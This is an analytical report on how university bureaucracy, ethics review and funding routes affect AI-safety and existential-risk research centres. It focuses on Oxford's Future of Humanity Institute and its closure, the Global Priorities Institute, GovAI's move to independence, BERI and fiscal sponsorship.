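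Delegation works best when the committee has written down which cases are routine. Otherwise a cautious officer will send everything to the meeting, and a careless one may approve a study like the Reddit experiment without consulting anyone. McIntosh, a Google-funded fellow at RMIT University Vietnam, opposes speeding up committees because they need time to deliberate. He wants universities to appoint someone to keep them informed about AI between meetings. He is concerned with university policy on AI, which may well merit long discussion. The need for deliberation is a weaker reason to make a minimal-risk user study wait two months. An ethics committee could certainly use the person he proposes, though, to explain what a new model does.

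### What review prevents

Researchers have measured how long ethics review takes far more carefully than how much harm it prevents. The modern system grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after a treatment became available. This history is a strong argument for independent review, but a university can't use it to decide whether a study of chatbots needs two weeks of review or ten.

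The harm a committee prevents is hard to observe, because a study it stops never takes place. The changes committees request offer a little evidence, and in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* they mainly concerned consent documents. Clearer consent forms help participants, but a committee could often correct one within days.

Delay can also do harm. It may have stopped some of the COVID-19 trials that Fast Grants funded, and delaying a study of a dangerous AI model could leave its users at risk for longer. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm AI research causes or how much delaying it causes. Even after the Reddit experiment, the university called the risks minimal, while Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

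A university could test a faster review by randomly assigning minimal-risk applications to a one-week check or the usual review, then comparing complaints, withdrawals and protocol breaches. To detect a difference in serious harm, several universities would have to pool their records. If one study in a thousand went badly wrong, a university that reviewed 500 a year would see one case every two years on average.

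## The Future of Humanity Institute's dispute with its faculty

At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), arguments over hiring, grants and paperwork grew into a dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy that lasted until the institute closed in 2024. It is the best-documented conflict between an existential-risk centre and its university, but most of the record comes from the institute's side. Sandberg, who wrote the institute's final report, worked there from 2006 until it closed. The fullest outside account is *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter by a journalist who interviewed many former staff. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a short general statement.

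### From a three-year project to 40 staff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million. The institute received a small part of this, enough to pay a few people for three years. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it took on some work mainly for the money. One later project, for a reinsurance company, examined the risks of a whole industry relying on the same imperfect models.

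Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about the dangers of AI far more capable than people, made the institute famous and attracted much larger donations. According to figures in Sandberg's report, its main early funders provided a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time.

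The institute used its new money to start a two-year programme for young researchers, pay for doctoral scholarships and set up teams on AI governance and biological risks. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors. By then, according to Ough, FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

The institute never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and its later hiring freezes, but does not say how much was left. Some of the money would have remained in 2020 even if hiring had gone perfectly. If each employee cost £75,000 a year, including overheads, 40 people would have cost £3 million a year, and the grant alone would have lasted more than four years. The unspent money is therefore better evidence of a problem in 2023 than in 2020.

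### The freeze and the closure

In late 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute lost permission to hire staff, recruit new research scholars or raise money. Its closure statement attributes the freeze to the faculty, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. The two sides occasionally negotiated exceptions.

FHI was unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze because it gave most recruits contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered an extension to about 30% of them. He defends this policy on the grounds that it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. But the policy meant that FHI needed new recruits just to stay the same size. If 40 people had contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 contracts would end in the first year and about 11 of those people would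 leave. Without recruitment, the institute would shrink to about 29 people after one year and 21 after two.

FHI declined quickly. Its largest team, AI governance, left the university in 2021, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned that August. By June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh left, the institute had only as many people as in 2017. Singh had sometimes worked 22 hours a day, and the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. The institute also lost the ability to update its own website in 2022.

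In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release it. In the email he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. The university suspended him during an investigation. Former staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with them during the suspension, because that was a matter for the director, who was barred from doing any work for FHI. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

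Late in 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. In March 2024, Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned that the institute was closing when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### The institute's complaints

The best-known complaint is about a small grant that involved 308 emails, even though both the funder and the university had already approved the money. An administrator jokingly named this amount of work "one Oxford". At five minutes per email, reading and writing them would take about 26 hours, or more than three working days. Sandberg does not report how many weeks the process lasted or who sent most of the messages. Since the case became an office joke, it was probably one of the worst, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical grant took.

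Sandberg's complaint about senior appointments matters more for AI research. He writes that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The other faculty has little reason to share responsibility for an expensive post it does not control. The institute also struggled to hire people without a conventional academic background, which Sandberg says sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups.

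Bostrom told Ough that the faculty thought about jobs on a completely different timescale. He said it hired someone to teach ancient philosophy, waited 40 years for that person to retire and then hired another. The faculty had good reasons to plan this way, since it has to teach the same core subjects every year, but its approach did not suit FHI, which had short grants and wanted to change its research as new questions arose. A former staff member said FHI had lost a new recruit because the faculty was slow.

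During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI that advised officials from several governments. He wanted to expand it to produce forecasts for the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept. Part of the difficulty was that the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

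Some FHI staff believe that people died because of such obstacles. That depends on whether the new forecasts would have been accurate and whether governments would have acted on them, which nobody can know. But the project is a clear example of research that loses most of its value within months, and the existing team already had the users and experience to start quickly.

### What the institute got wrong

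Sandberg admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also says it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. Internally, he says, the institute was slow to replace an informal way of working that suited a handful of researchers but not 40 people.

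Some of the friction came from minor breaches of the rules, each of which made work for someone in the faculty who gained nothing from it. The university reprimanded staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough adds in his magazine article *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill.

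Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom's management in his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but wrote that he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well meant, but said that it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

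The most detailed criticism comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI from 2011 to 2015. Ough quotes a comment he wrote after the closure, saying that the institute's uncooperativeness kept doing it serious harm. In the same online discussion, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that when he arrived, his colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. He started meeting the administrator monthly to explain FHI's plans and work out how to achieve them.

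Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes the institute had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or warn someone in advance. Its earlier habits had created a lot of extra work for the administrator, who now began working overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stranded at an airport. Twelve one-hour meetings a year would also have taken less of the institute's time than the 308 emails about one grant.

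Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks poor handling of the relationship with the faculty was probably the largest cause of FHI's end. In his view, Bostrom used up goodwill on matters that had little to do with research, such as fonts, and the institute then lacked it for more important requests. But he also says the university behaved very badly at times.

His evidence is first-hand, but he left before the £13.3 million grant and the freeze. He accepts that relations may have been too bad by the later years for friendly meetings to work. Another former administrator, who spent three and a half years at FHI, praised his work there but divided the blame differently.

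### Was conflict the price of independence?

An admirer of FHI who had never worked there argued instead, in that discussion, that universities constantly push unusual research groups to become ordinary ones, and that a director who resists is bound to make some visible mistakes. In his opinion, FHI kept its independence longer than any similar institution, while centres that tried harder to please their universities produced weaker ideas. He thought the institute might have done better to fight harder, for example by threatening to leave before the freeze had done so much damage.

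Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agrees. He believes that the stubbornness that annoyed the faculty also allowed Bostrom to create FHI, and that few other people would have resisted the pressure to do more conventional work. But he distinguishes between protecting the research and refusing to follow procedures that did not affect it. He argues that a centre that does unusual research should try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

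The known examples mostly support him. Completing a risk assessment before a trip would not have changed anyone's conclusions about AI. FHI would have found it harder to avoid conflict over hiring from outside philosophy or changing its research agenda at short notice, because it could not have given these up without becoming a different kind of institute. Even there, people would have been more likely to grant FHI an exception if they had not already found it exhausting to work with.

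The idea that FHI should have threatened to leave Oxford is more plausible for the later years. By then it had generous funding and well-known researchers, so it could probably have survived outside the university, at least until too many of those researchers had left.

### Testing the rival causes

The 1996 email became public more than two years after the freeze began, so it cannot have caused the freeze. FTX's collapse in late 2022, which embarrassed FHI because the exchange's founder was a prominent supporter of its field, also came too late to be the cause. Both could still have influenced the decision in late 2023 to let the remaining contracts run out. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email played a part in the closure and was told it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him.

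The pandemic explains the start of the freeze much better. One commenter argued online that all of Oxford stopped hiring when COVID-19 arrived, so FHI had not been singled out. A former FHI employee replied that the freeze was specific to FHI, and that another institute in the same faculty kept hiring long after FHI had to stop.

The employee's version is more convincing. A university short of money might stop hiring for a while, but it has no financial reason to stop a research group from raising donations. Philanthropists also paid for much of FHI's work, so leaving its posts empty would have saved the university little. And the freeze lasted long after the worst of the pandemic.

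Slow rules explain the 308 emails, the lost recruit and the abandoned forecasting project, but not why the faculty stopped most hiring. An overworked office usually gets slower for everybody, whereas this restriction applied to only one institute.

Poor relations could explain that difference. Several former staff members told Ough that relations had worsened when a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, and every former staff member he spoke to believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute's work. An anonymous post from early 2023, however, said that the faculty had stopped FHI from hiring until it resolved its administrative problems. If so, the institute had some chance of ending the freeze itself, but no public document from the faculty confirms that it set such a condition.

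That was also the year of the £13.3 million grant, so it is hard to separate the effect of a new chair from the effect of rapid growth. A small faculty office that had once handled a few appointments a year suddenly had to handle dozens, many of them for people on short contracts who would soon need replacing. It would have struggled even if relations had been good. Most likely, the growth overloaded the faculty, and years of irritation had left it with little desire to find a solution. The evidence does not show how much each contributed.

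### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest comparison to FHI. It studied how to do the most good, including by reducing existential risk. It belonged to the same faculty as FHI, shared a building with it and had the same major funder. Former FHI staff say that GPI was still hiring after FHI had to stop, which suggests that the faculty's general rules did not make recruitment impossible.

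But the two institutes differed in several ways that could have made GPI easier to manage:

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2005 | 2018 |
| Director | Bostrom throughout | First Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, then an economist |
| Main fields | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, biosecurity, policy | Philosophy, economics, psychology |
| Typical output | Papers, books, reports and policy advice, with little pressure to publish in journals | Journal articles and academic working papers |
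| Closed | April 2024 | July 2025 |

Ough calls GPI less zany and more academically legible than FHI, meaning that other academics could easily recognise its work as research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told him that the faculty valued papers in prestigious, peer-reviewed journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. GPI produced the kind of papers the faculty valued. Greaves was also senior in the faculty's own field, although her successor, Vivalt, came from the University of Toronto's economics department.

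GPI also had money held outside Oxford, which can pay for some help without passing through the faculty's office. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about £2.1 million for GPI's operating costs through an outside charity, and later recommended two more, worth about £2.4 million in total, through that charity and the university. One online commenter suggested that such an arrangement explained why GPI could hire, but the former FHI employee replied that most or all of GPI's staff were university employees.

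Ough wrote that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, but it has since closed, at the end of July 2025, according to its own *History of GPI*. The history gives no reason for the closure and mentions no dispute. Institutes can also close because they run out of money or key people leave, so the closure does not prove that GPI had the same problems as FHI.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that the faculty refused to host this kind of research, or that its rules alone caused the freeze. It cannot show that better management would have saved FHI, because it covers only two institutes and they differed in many ways.

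### What Oxford has said

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson recognised the institute's contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue work in the field. The statement barely explains why the structure had stopped working.

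Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason: it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute. Ough's source for this is Bostrom, not an Oxford document. The reason is consistent with Sandberg's complaint that the faculty lacked the capacity to process FHI's appointments. Both sides may therefore have thought the faculty had too few administrators, though they would disagree about who had created so much work for the administrators.

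Money can usually fix a shortage of administrators. At £60,000 a year each, including overheads, three extra administrators would have cost £900,000 over five years, about 7% of the £13.3 million grant. Ough does not report whether anyone proposed this. Open Philanthropy and the faculty would both have had to agree, and the faculty might have worried about having to keep the new staff after the grant ended.

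Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely different staff. Ough assumes the university intended it as a replacement. He offers no direct evidence for this, but the new lab suggests that the faculty was still willing to host research on the future of AI. It may have wanted to avoid hosting an institute as large and independent as FHI.

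### Other centres and other parts of Oxford

Published complaints from other existential-risk centres are much less detailed. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, has described years of frustration there. His main complaint is about control rather than paperwork. He was too junior to have Bostrom's freedom, and he answered to a board of professors who mostly worked in other fields and had different ideas about what the centre should do. In 2015 he considered resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

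Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience shows a drawback of cooperation that can be hard to see in the FHI case. A centre with a board of established professors may get things approved more easily, but the board will also influence what the centre studies. He rejects the accusation that the Cambridge centre did more harm than good, and says that its shared direction had advantages and disadvantages. His account describes one person's experience of one period, so it is not evidence of how the centre's staff in general regard the university.

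FHI had good relations with other parts of Oxford. Sandberg writes warmly about the Oxford Martin School, which funded FHI in its early years, introduced it to researchers in other fields and supported its outreach to policymakers. He also describes the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with FHI for years, as a natural ally. After FHI closed, Toby Ord, one of its philosophers, continued his work on AI governance at the Martin School.

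Both allies were interdisciplinary or had aims close to FHI's own. During the freeze, senior staff looked for a similar home. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges and held talks with the physics department about a transfer, but neither plan succeeded. Ough reports that some of them suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer. They also considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. Another option was to leave Oxford, but many were reluctant to give up the university's name.

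### Warning signs for a director

FHI's staff anticipated some of the danger. In 2019 they listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many of the suggestions involved administrative trouble, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. One person worried that too much of the institute's work went into private documents that nobody else read, and a participant later told Ough that this seemed to have happened to the list too.

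A director could check for the following signs every few months.

| Warning sign | What happened at FHI | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Spending falls far behind the plan | A large part of the £13.3 million stayed unspent | Find out which step is holding up appointments, and offer to pay for more administrators |
| Contracts approach their end without a decision | The faculty let the last contracts run out | Ask for a decision at least six months before each end date |
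| A restriction applies to only one centre | FHI could not hire while GPI could | Ask for the reasons, the conditions for lifting it and a review date, all in writing |
| One or two people keep the centre running | Singh worked up to 22 hours a day | Hire a second administrator before hiring more researchers |
| The host keeps complaining about small breaches | Email accounts, travel forms, a SIM card | Fix them at once, since it costs almost nothing |
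| Requests go over the faculty's head | FHI asked its largest donor to lobby the vice-chancellor for more autonomy | Resume regular meetings with the faculty first |

The unspent balance is useful only if the director compares it with a plan. Suppose a centre receives £10 million for five years and plans to spend £1 million in the first year, while it recruits, and £2.25 million in each of the next four. If it has spent £1.5 million after two years instead of £3.25 million, it is almost a year behind, but a director who looks only at the £8.5 million balance may feel reassured.

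Late renewals do damage even if the university eventually says yes, because researchers start looking for other jobs well before their contracts end.

Going to a more senior officer can also backfire. Former staff told Ough that Open Philanthropy's approach to the vice-chancellor was badly received at Oxford. A donor has some influence over a university, but the faculty's administrators still have to process every appointment afterwards.

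A director should also decide early what would justify leaving. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and limits were accumulating. That decision is hard to make during a dispute, because the next meeting might always solve the problem. A centre could agree with its funder in advance to begin moving if a freeze lasts 12 months. With contracts as short as FHI's, a centre of 40 people would have only about 15 of them left after three years of a complete freeze.

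## Working through an outside organisation or leaving the university

If a university stops a centre from hiring, an outside charity may be able to buy equipment and employ people for the centre without it leaving the university. The centre could also move a project to a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money, employs people and signs contracts for projects that are not legal entities. Or it could become an independent organisation.

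| | Support charity | Fiscal sponsor | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the project belongs | The university | Usually the sponsor | The organisation itself |
| Who employs new staff | The charity | Usually the sponsor | The organisation |
| Cost | Sometimes free, because donors pay | Often 5% to 15% of the budget | Its own administrators, audits and insurance |
| Ethics review | The university's committee | The project has to arrange it | The organisation has to arrange it |
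| Doctoral students | Yes | Only through a university partner | Only through a university partner |

### How the Berkeley initiative works

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that handles purchasing, hiring and paperwork for researchers who work on existential risk. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, according to the EA Forum entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Despite its name, it is independent of UC Berkeley, and its staff work remotely.

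University research groups and individual academics can apply for BERI's support. In its 2023 call for applications, BERI offered successful applicants free help with things that are difficult or impossible to get through a university, such as equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel and experts to help with research. If BERI pays for software itself, the purchase doesn't have to go through the university's purchasing office.

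BERI published calls for new collaborators in May 2020, April 2021, May 2022 and July 2023. If it still takes applications about once a year, a group that decides to apply only when its university delays a purchase may have to wait months, so groups would do better to join before they need anything.

Most of the people BERI employs work for the groups it supports. The team that runs the charity itself is small, and in October 2024 BERI was recruiting for it for only the second time in five years. In 2026, for example, BERI advertised for an assistant to work ten hours a week for a robotics-safety laboratory at Princeton, at $35 to $50 an hour. The first contract would last six months, and BERI strongly expected to extend it if fundraising succeeded. Pay for the six months would total about $9,100 to $13,000. Few university posts are that small, and approving one might take a committee more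 hours than the assistant would work in the first month.

BERI has grown quickly. By July 2023 it had provided more than $6 million in support to university groups, and it now reports spending over $33 million on programmes since 2017. The two figures may not cover the same activities, because BERI also acts as a fiscal sponsor. It reports more than $8.26 million in grants for 2025.

The number of groups BERI supports is less clear. In its 2026 advertisement, BERI said it supported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. Its website gives a total of more than 150 groups and projects in one place and more than 115 in another, so the 115 may include groups that no longer receive support.

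A few people at BERI do a lot of the work. In another copy of the 2026 advertisement, BERI expects its next deputy director to spend about 35% of the job directly supporting collaborations, including hiring rounds, payments and purchases. In a year of 48 forty-hour weeks, that is 672 hours, or about six hours for each of 115 groups. The executive director and new staff will add to this, but a group that needs two complicated recruitments could use up its six hours in the first week. A centre that moves its hiring from an overworked faculty office to a charity may gain less time than it hopes if the charity's staff are overworked too.

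The best evidence that the help saves time comes from BERI's own survey of 58 people it supports, 28 of whom replied in January 2022. On average, they said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have taken longer or required more of their effort. In the remaining 11% or so, BERI made little difference or caused delay, though only one respondent reported that it had slowed any projects down.

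These answers have the same weakness as the Fast Grants survey, because grateful people were guessing what would have happened without free help. BERI also deliberately chose people it had helped recently, and the averages give a researcher with one project as much weight as a researcher with twenty. But the 54% is easier to believe than the 35%, because a researcher who has bought things both ways can compare them from experience.

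Cyclotron Road, a programme at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tells participants that a consultant's contract takes at least three weeks to go through the laboratory's purchasing office, and that the consultant can't start until the office has issued a purchase order. A small charity could probably sign a simple contract in a few days.

### The Future of Humanity Foundation

A centre can also have its own outside charity. The Future of Humanity Foundation was separate from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), but little public information exists about what it did. A former employee who worked in the institute's offices from October 2021 to January 2023 heard nothing about the foundation there.

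One online commenter believed, without giving evidence, that FHI had been trying to use an outside body to get round its department, as he thought the Global Priorities Institute had done. If the foundation was meant to rescue FHI, it did not succeed. Public information does not show whether it paid for research or employed anyone, so it is a poor example for other centres.

### Paying a fiscal sponsor

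Fiscal sponsors are more open about their terms. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes an American nonprofit that does its own research and hosts outside teams. It holds their grants, pays their staff, keeps their accounts and files their tax returns. The teams do the research, raise money and recruit people. Convergence Analysis wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, start within six months and are likely to get funding. It promises a yes or no within two weeks of an introductory call.

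Sponsors offer two main kinds of agreement. Under what Americans call Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which is responsible for the project's staff and activities. Under Model C, the project has its own organisation, and the sponsor receives grants for it and passes them on. Model C is usually cheaper, but the project has to employ its own people. A university group that needs two researchers on another organisation's payroll therefore needs something like Model A.

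The table shows the fees on a budget of $200,000 a year. Some of these fees come from Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* and Panorama Global's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, which describe sponsors outside the AI field.

| Sponsor | Sponsor is responsible for the staff | Sponsor only passes on grants |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | About $14,000 (7%) | No separate rate published |
| Educopia | $30,000 (15%) | $20,000 (10%) |
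| Panorama Global | $20,000–$24,000 (10–12%) | $10,000–$12,000 (5–6%) |

These fees are well below the indirect costs that American universities add to federal grants. But private foundations often pay universities a lower rate, and a sponsor's fee normally doesn't cover offices, libraries or an ethics committee.

The agreement with the sponsor matters at least as much as the fee. The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information* recommends that it cover how the two sides will resolve conflicts, who owns the results, who buys insurance and what happens if the project closes. For AI research, ownership of the software and test data is probably the most important of these, because a team that later wants to move to a university or its own organisation will need the right to take them, along with any unspent money.

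### GovAI leaves Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of research groups at Yale and Oxford and became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it announced that it would become an independent nonprofit.

GovAI said it left Oxford when it did because its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI company. The university said that he could not hold both posts and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. GovAI had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly for the "much lower administrative overhead" and partly for more room to expand. Most of its members also worked outside Oxford.

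Sandberg gives a different account in his history of FHI. He writes that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration, and he doesn't mention DeepMind.

The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. "Administrative overhead" can mean paperwork as well as fees, and the university's refusal of a joint post was itself a restriction, though the faculty may not have imposed it. The team also left after FHI had lost permission to hire and raise money, which GovAI did not mention in its announcement. GovAI had good reason to be tactful, because several of its researchers still worked at Oxford and needed the university's approval to take part in the new organisation. Sandberg was writing after the institute had closed, so he had less reason to be tactful and more to be resentful. Most likely, Dafoe's job offer determined when the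 team left, and the freeze and paperwork made staying unattractive. If the university had allowed the joint post, GovAI might have stayed another year or two, but it still could not have recruited freely.

Oxford also had a case for refusing. A professor who leads research on how governments should regulate AI companies has an obvious conflict of interest if one of those companies pays him. A reader commenting on the announcement asked how GovAI would handle this problem in its research on regulation. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and that it did not want any one sector to hold a majority on its board. It later published a conflict-of-interest policy and said it took no money from private companies.

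So the problem remained after independence, but the decision moved from the university to GovAI. When the organisation relaunched, Dafoe became its president and an adviser, and Ben Garfinkel led it as acting director while still a research fellow at FHI. Oxford was evidently willing to let a researcher hold a second post at a nonprofit, so its objection probably concerned DeepMind or the seniority of the job.

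GovAI's move also depended on temporary fiscal sponsorship from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same building. At first GovAI had no board and was still raising money. It stayed in that building, alongside FHI, which let its researchers leave the university without losing touch with their colleagues.

GovAI has done well since then. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 the organisation's most productive year for research, and reports that GovAI accepted its largest group of year-long visitors and opened a London office. This is GovAI's own assessment, and the organisation has benefited from a surge of interest in AI policy. But FHI worked in the same field and shrank until it closed, so leaving almost certainly helped the team to grow.

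Researchers may also work outside a university for reasons other than speed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio emphasised protection from commercial and government pressure when he launched LawZero, a nonprofit for AI-safety research, in June 2025.

### What a project gives up outside a university

Only a university can award a doctorate. An independent institute can host students for a few months or pay for their research, but someone else has to supervise the degree. GovAI instead runs three-month fellowships, which train people quickly but don't give them a qualification that universities recognise when hiring. This restriction would have hurt FHI, which paid for doctoral scholarships across many departments.

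Staff may also lose job security. Fixed-term university contracts are not very secure either, but a university has other income and may be able to move someone to another project, whereas a small charity that loses its main grant may have to dismiss everyone. Sponsoring visas can also be harder. A British employer needs its own licence, and an American charity is exempt from the H-1B lottery if research is one of its fundamental activities or it has certain ties to a university. A charity that mainly handles administration for others may not qualify, although a researcher it employs can still be exempt if they spend at least half their time working at a university.

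The loss of standing is harder to measure. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on an online forum, concedes that universities are slow, bureaucratic and too interested in credentials, but argues that the public relies on them to tell science from quackery. It also argues that publishing papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that universities provide the mentoring the field needs. One critic replied that academia might work out how to control advanced AI in 100 years, but that people need an answer in ten. Another pointed out that companies and independent researchers had made much of the progress in understanding how AI models work internally.

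Neither side offers data, and the essay's writer ended up agreeing that the best place to do the work depends on the person and the project. Academic standing probably matters most for work that must persuade sceptical outsiders. A government committee may give more weight to a professor than to an unfamiliar institute, while engineers can test a new method themselves.

Losing access to journals matters less to technical researchers, who post most of their papers online for free, than to historians and lawyers, who need expensive databases. An unpaid university affiliation may provide that access.

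If a university researcher runs the study, the university's ethics committee still has to approve it, even if a charity pays the assistants. An independent organisation using private money may have no legal duty to obtain ethics review. It can pay an outside board to review the study, and it should, because volunteers face the same risks and many journals ask for proof of approval. The Reddit experiment showed how easily responsibility becomes unclear when a researcher leaves the university during a project. If a researcher moves to a new organisation, the study should be approved again before anyone recruits more volunteers.

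### Unclear employers, unhappy hosts and single donors

Suppose a charity employs a researcher who works in a university office and takes instructions from a professor. If the researcher is injured, complains about the professor or writes valuable software, it may be unclear which organisation is responsible, because the charity signed the contract but the professor makes the daily decisions. A short written agreement between the charity and the university can settle this, along with practical matters such as building access, email accounts and insurance.

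Calling the researcher a contractor does not remove the problem. California, for example, has strict rules on who counts as a contractor, and BERI lists knowledge of these rules among the skills its deputy director should learn.

University administrators may also object if they discover that a centre has been hiring through a charity during a freeze, because they may reasonably conclude that it is evading their decision. They can refuse the new staff desks or stop the professor from supervising them. If the centre's relations with its faculty are already bad, using a charity secretly could do more damage than the delay it avoids. The director should tell the head of department before hiring this way and explain which costs and duties the university will be spared.

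Leaving a host organisation can also end a charity's support. One respondent to BERI's survey had left an organisation, no longer qualified for BERI's help and had to move the work elsewhere. A centre that plans to leave its university should first check whether the charity will continue to support it.

Outside charities often rely on very few donors. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and about $6.7 million from everyone else. Tallinn had therefore given about 41% of the total, though not necessarily 41% of BERI's own running costs, because some of the money was for collaborations with other organisations. If one such donor lost interest, many groups at different universities could lose help at the same time. The number of groups BERI accepts can also depend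 on a particular gift, as when Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 intake.

A charity may also have to return a grant after receiving it. BERI received $100,000 from the Future Fund before FTX collapsed, and in 2024 it announced that it had returned all its FTX money as part of a settlement. A charity that had already spent such a grant on salaries would have to find the money elsewhere.

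Donors and universities can check a charity's accounts for some of these risks. In July 2025, BERI's *Transparency* page listed audited accounts and annual reports up to 2023, so the public documents did not yet cover much of its recent growth.

### One study by three routes

For the hypothetical study of AI agents, the table below compares an ordinary grant to a university, a fast grant to a university and a fast grant through a charity that already supports the centre. It assumes that the centre starts recruitment, purchasing and ethics review together once the agreement is signed, and that neither researcher needs a visa.

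| Step, in weeks | Ordinary grant, university | Fast grant, university | Fast grant, outside charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's decision | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Signing the agreement | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Recruiting two researchers | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Ethics review | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Buying access to the models | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Earliest start after application | Week 44 | Week 20 | Week 12 |

The 26 weeks are the National Science Foundation's six-month target, and the two weeks match the later rounds of Fast Grants. The other university times come from the earlier timetable, and the charity's times are assumptions. The charity takes nine weeks to recruit because it skips the three weeks allowed earlier for a university to approve and grade a post, but it still has to advertise, interview and wait for people to leave their current jobs.

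On all three routes, recruitment finishes after ethics review and purchasing, so it determines the start date. But with the ordinary grant, the funder's decision takes 26 of the 44 weeks, so finding a faster funder would help much more than shortening recruitment.

**The fast grant saves 24 weeks, and the charity saves another eight.** At 14 index points a year, the best AI models improve by about 6.5 points in 24 weeks and about 2 in eight weeks. If the alternative is a private foundation that decides in three months, the ordinary route would take 31 weeks and the fast grant would save only 11.

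On the charity route, ethics review finishes only one week before recruitment does. If the charity found both researchers two weeks sooner, the study would start only one week earlier, in week 11, because the team would have to wait for the ethics committee. A director who chooses this route should therefore apply for ethics review while the funder is still deciding, if the university allows it.

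A university could match much of the charity's speed by changing its own rules. If it trusted the funder and began recruiting as soon as the funder announced the award, recruitment would end in week 14. Ethics review would still start after the signature and end in week 16, so the study would begin four weeks later than through the charity. If ethics review also began at the announcement, the gap would fall to two weeks.

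The charity makes a bigger difference to a small project. Suppose one of the centre's existing researchers wants to test a new model in a study that needs no volunteers. With a fast grant to the university, the work starts in week 13, after two weeks for the decision, six for the signature and five for the purchase. Through the charity, it starts in week 4. The researcher saves nine weeks on a project that might take only three months.

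Notice periods can offset some of the benefit. If the best candidate has to give three months' notice instead of one, every route takes about nine weeks longer, because a charity cannot make another employer release someone sooner.

The charity's fee also reduces what the grant can pay for. At 7% of spending, the fee would leave about $178,000 of an average Fast Grant. That might pay two researchers for less than a year.

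### Choosing a route

The ordinary university route suits research that will still be useful in two years, particularly if it involves doctoral students, patients or large amounts of public money. It also suits a centre whose university recruits before contracts are final, since an outside charity would save it only a few weeks.

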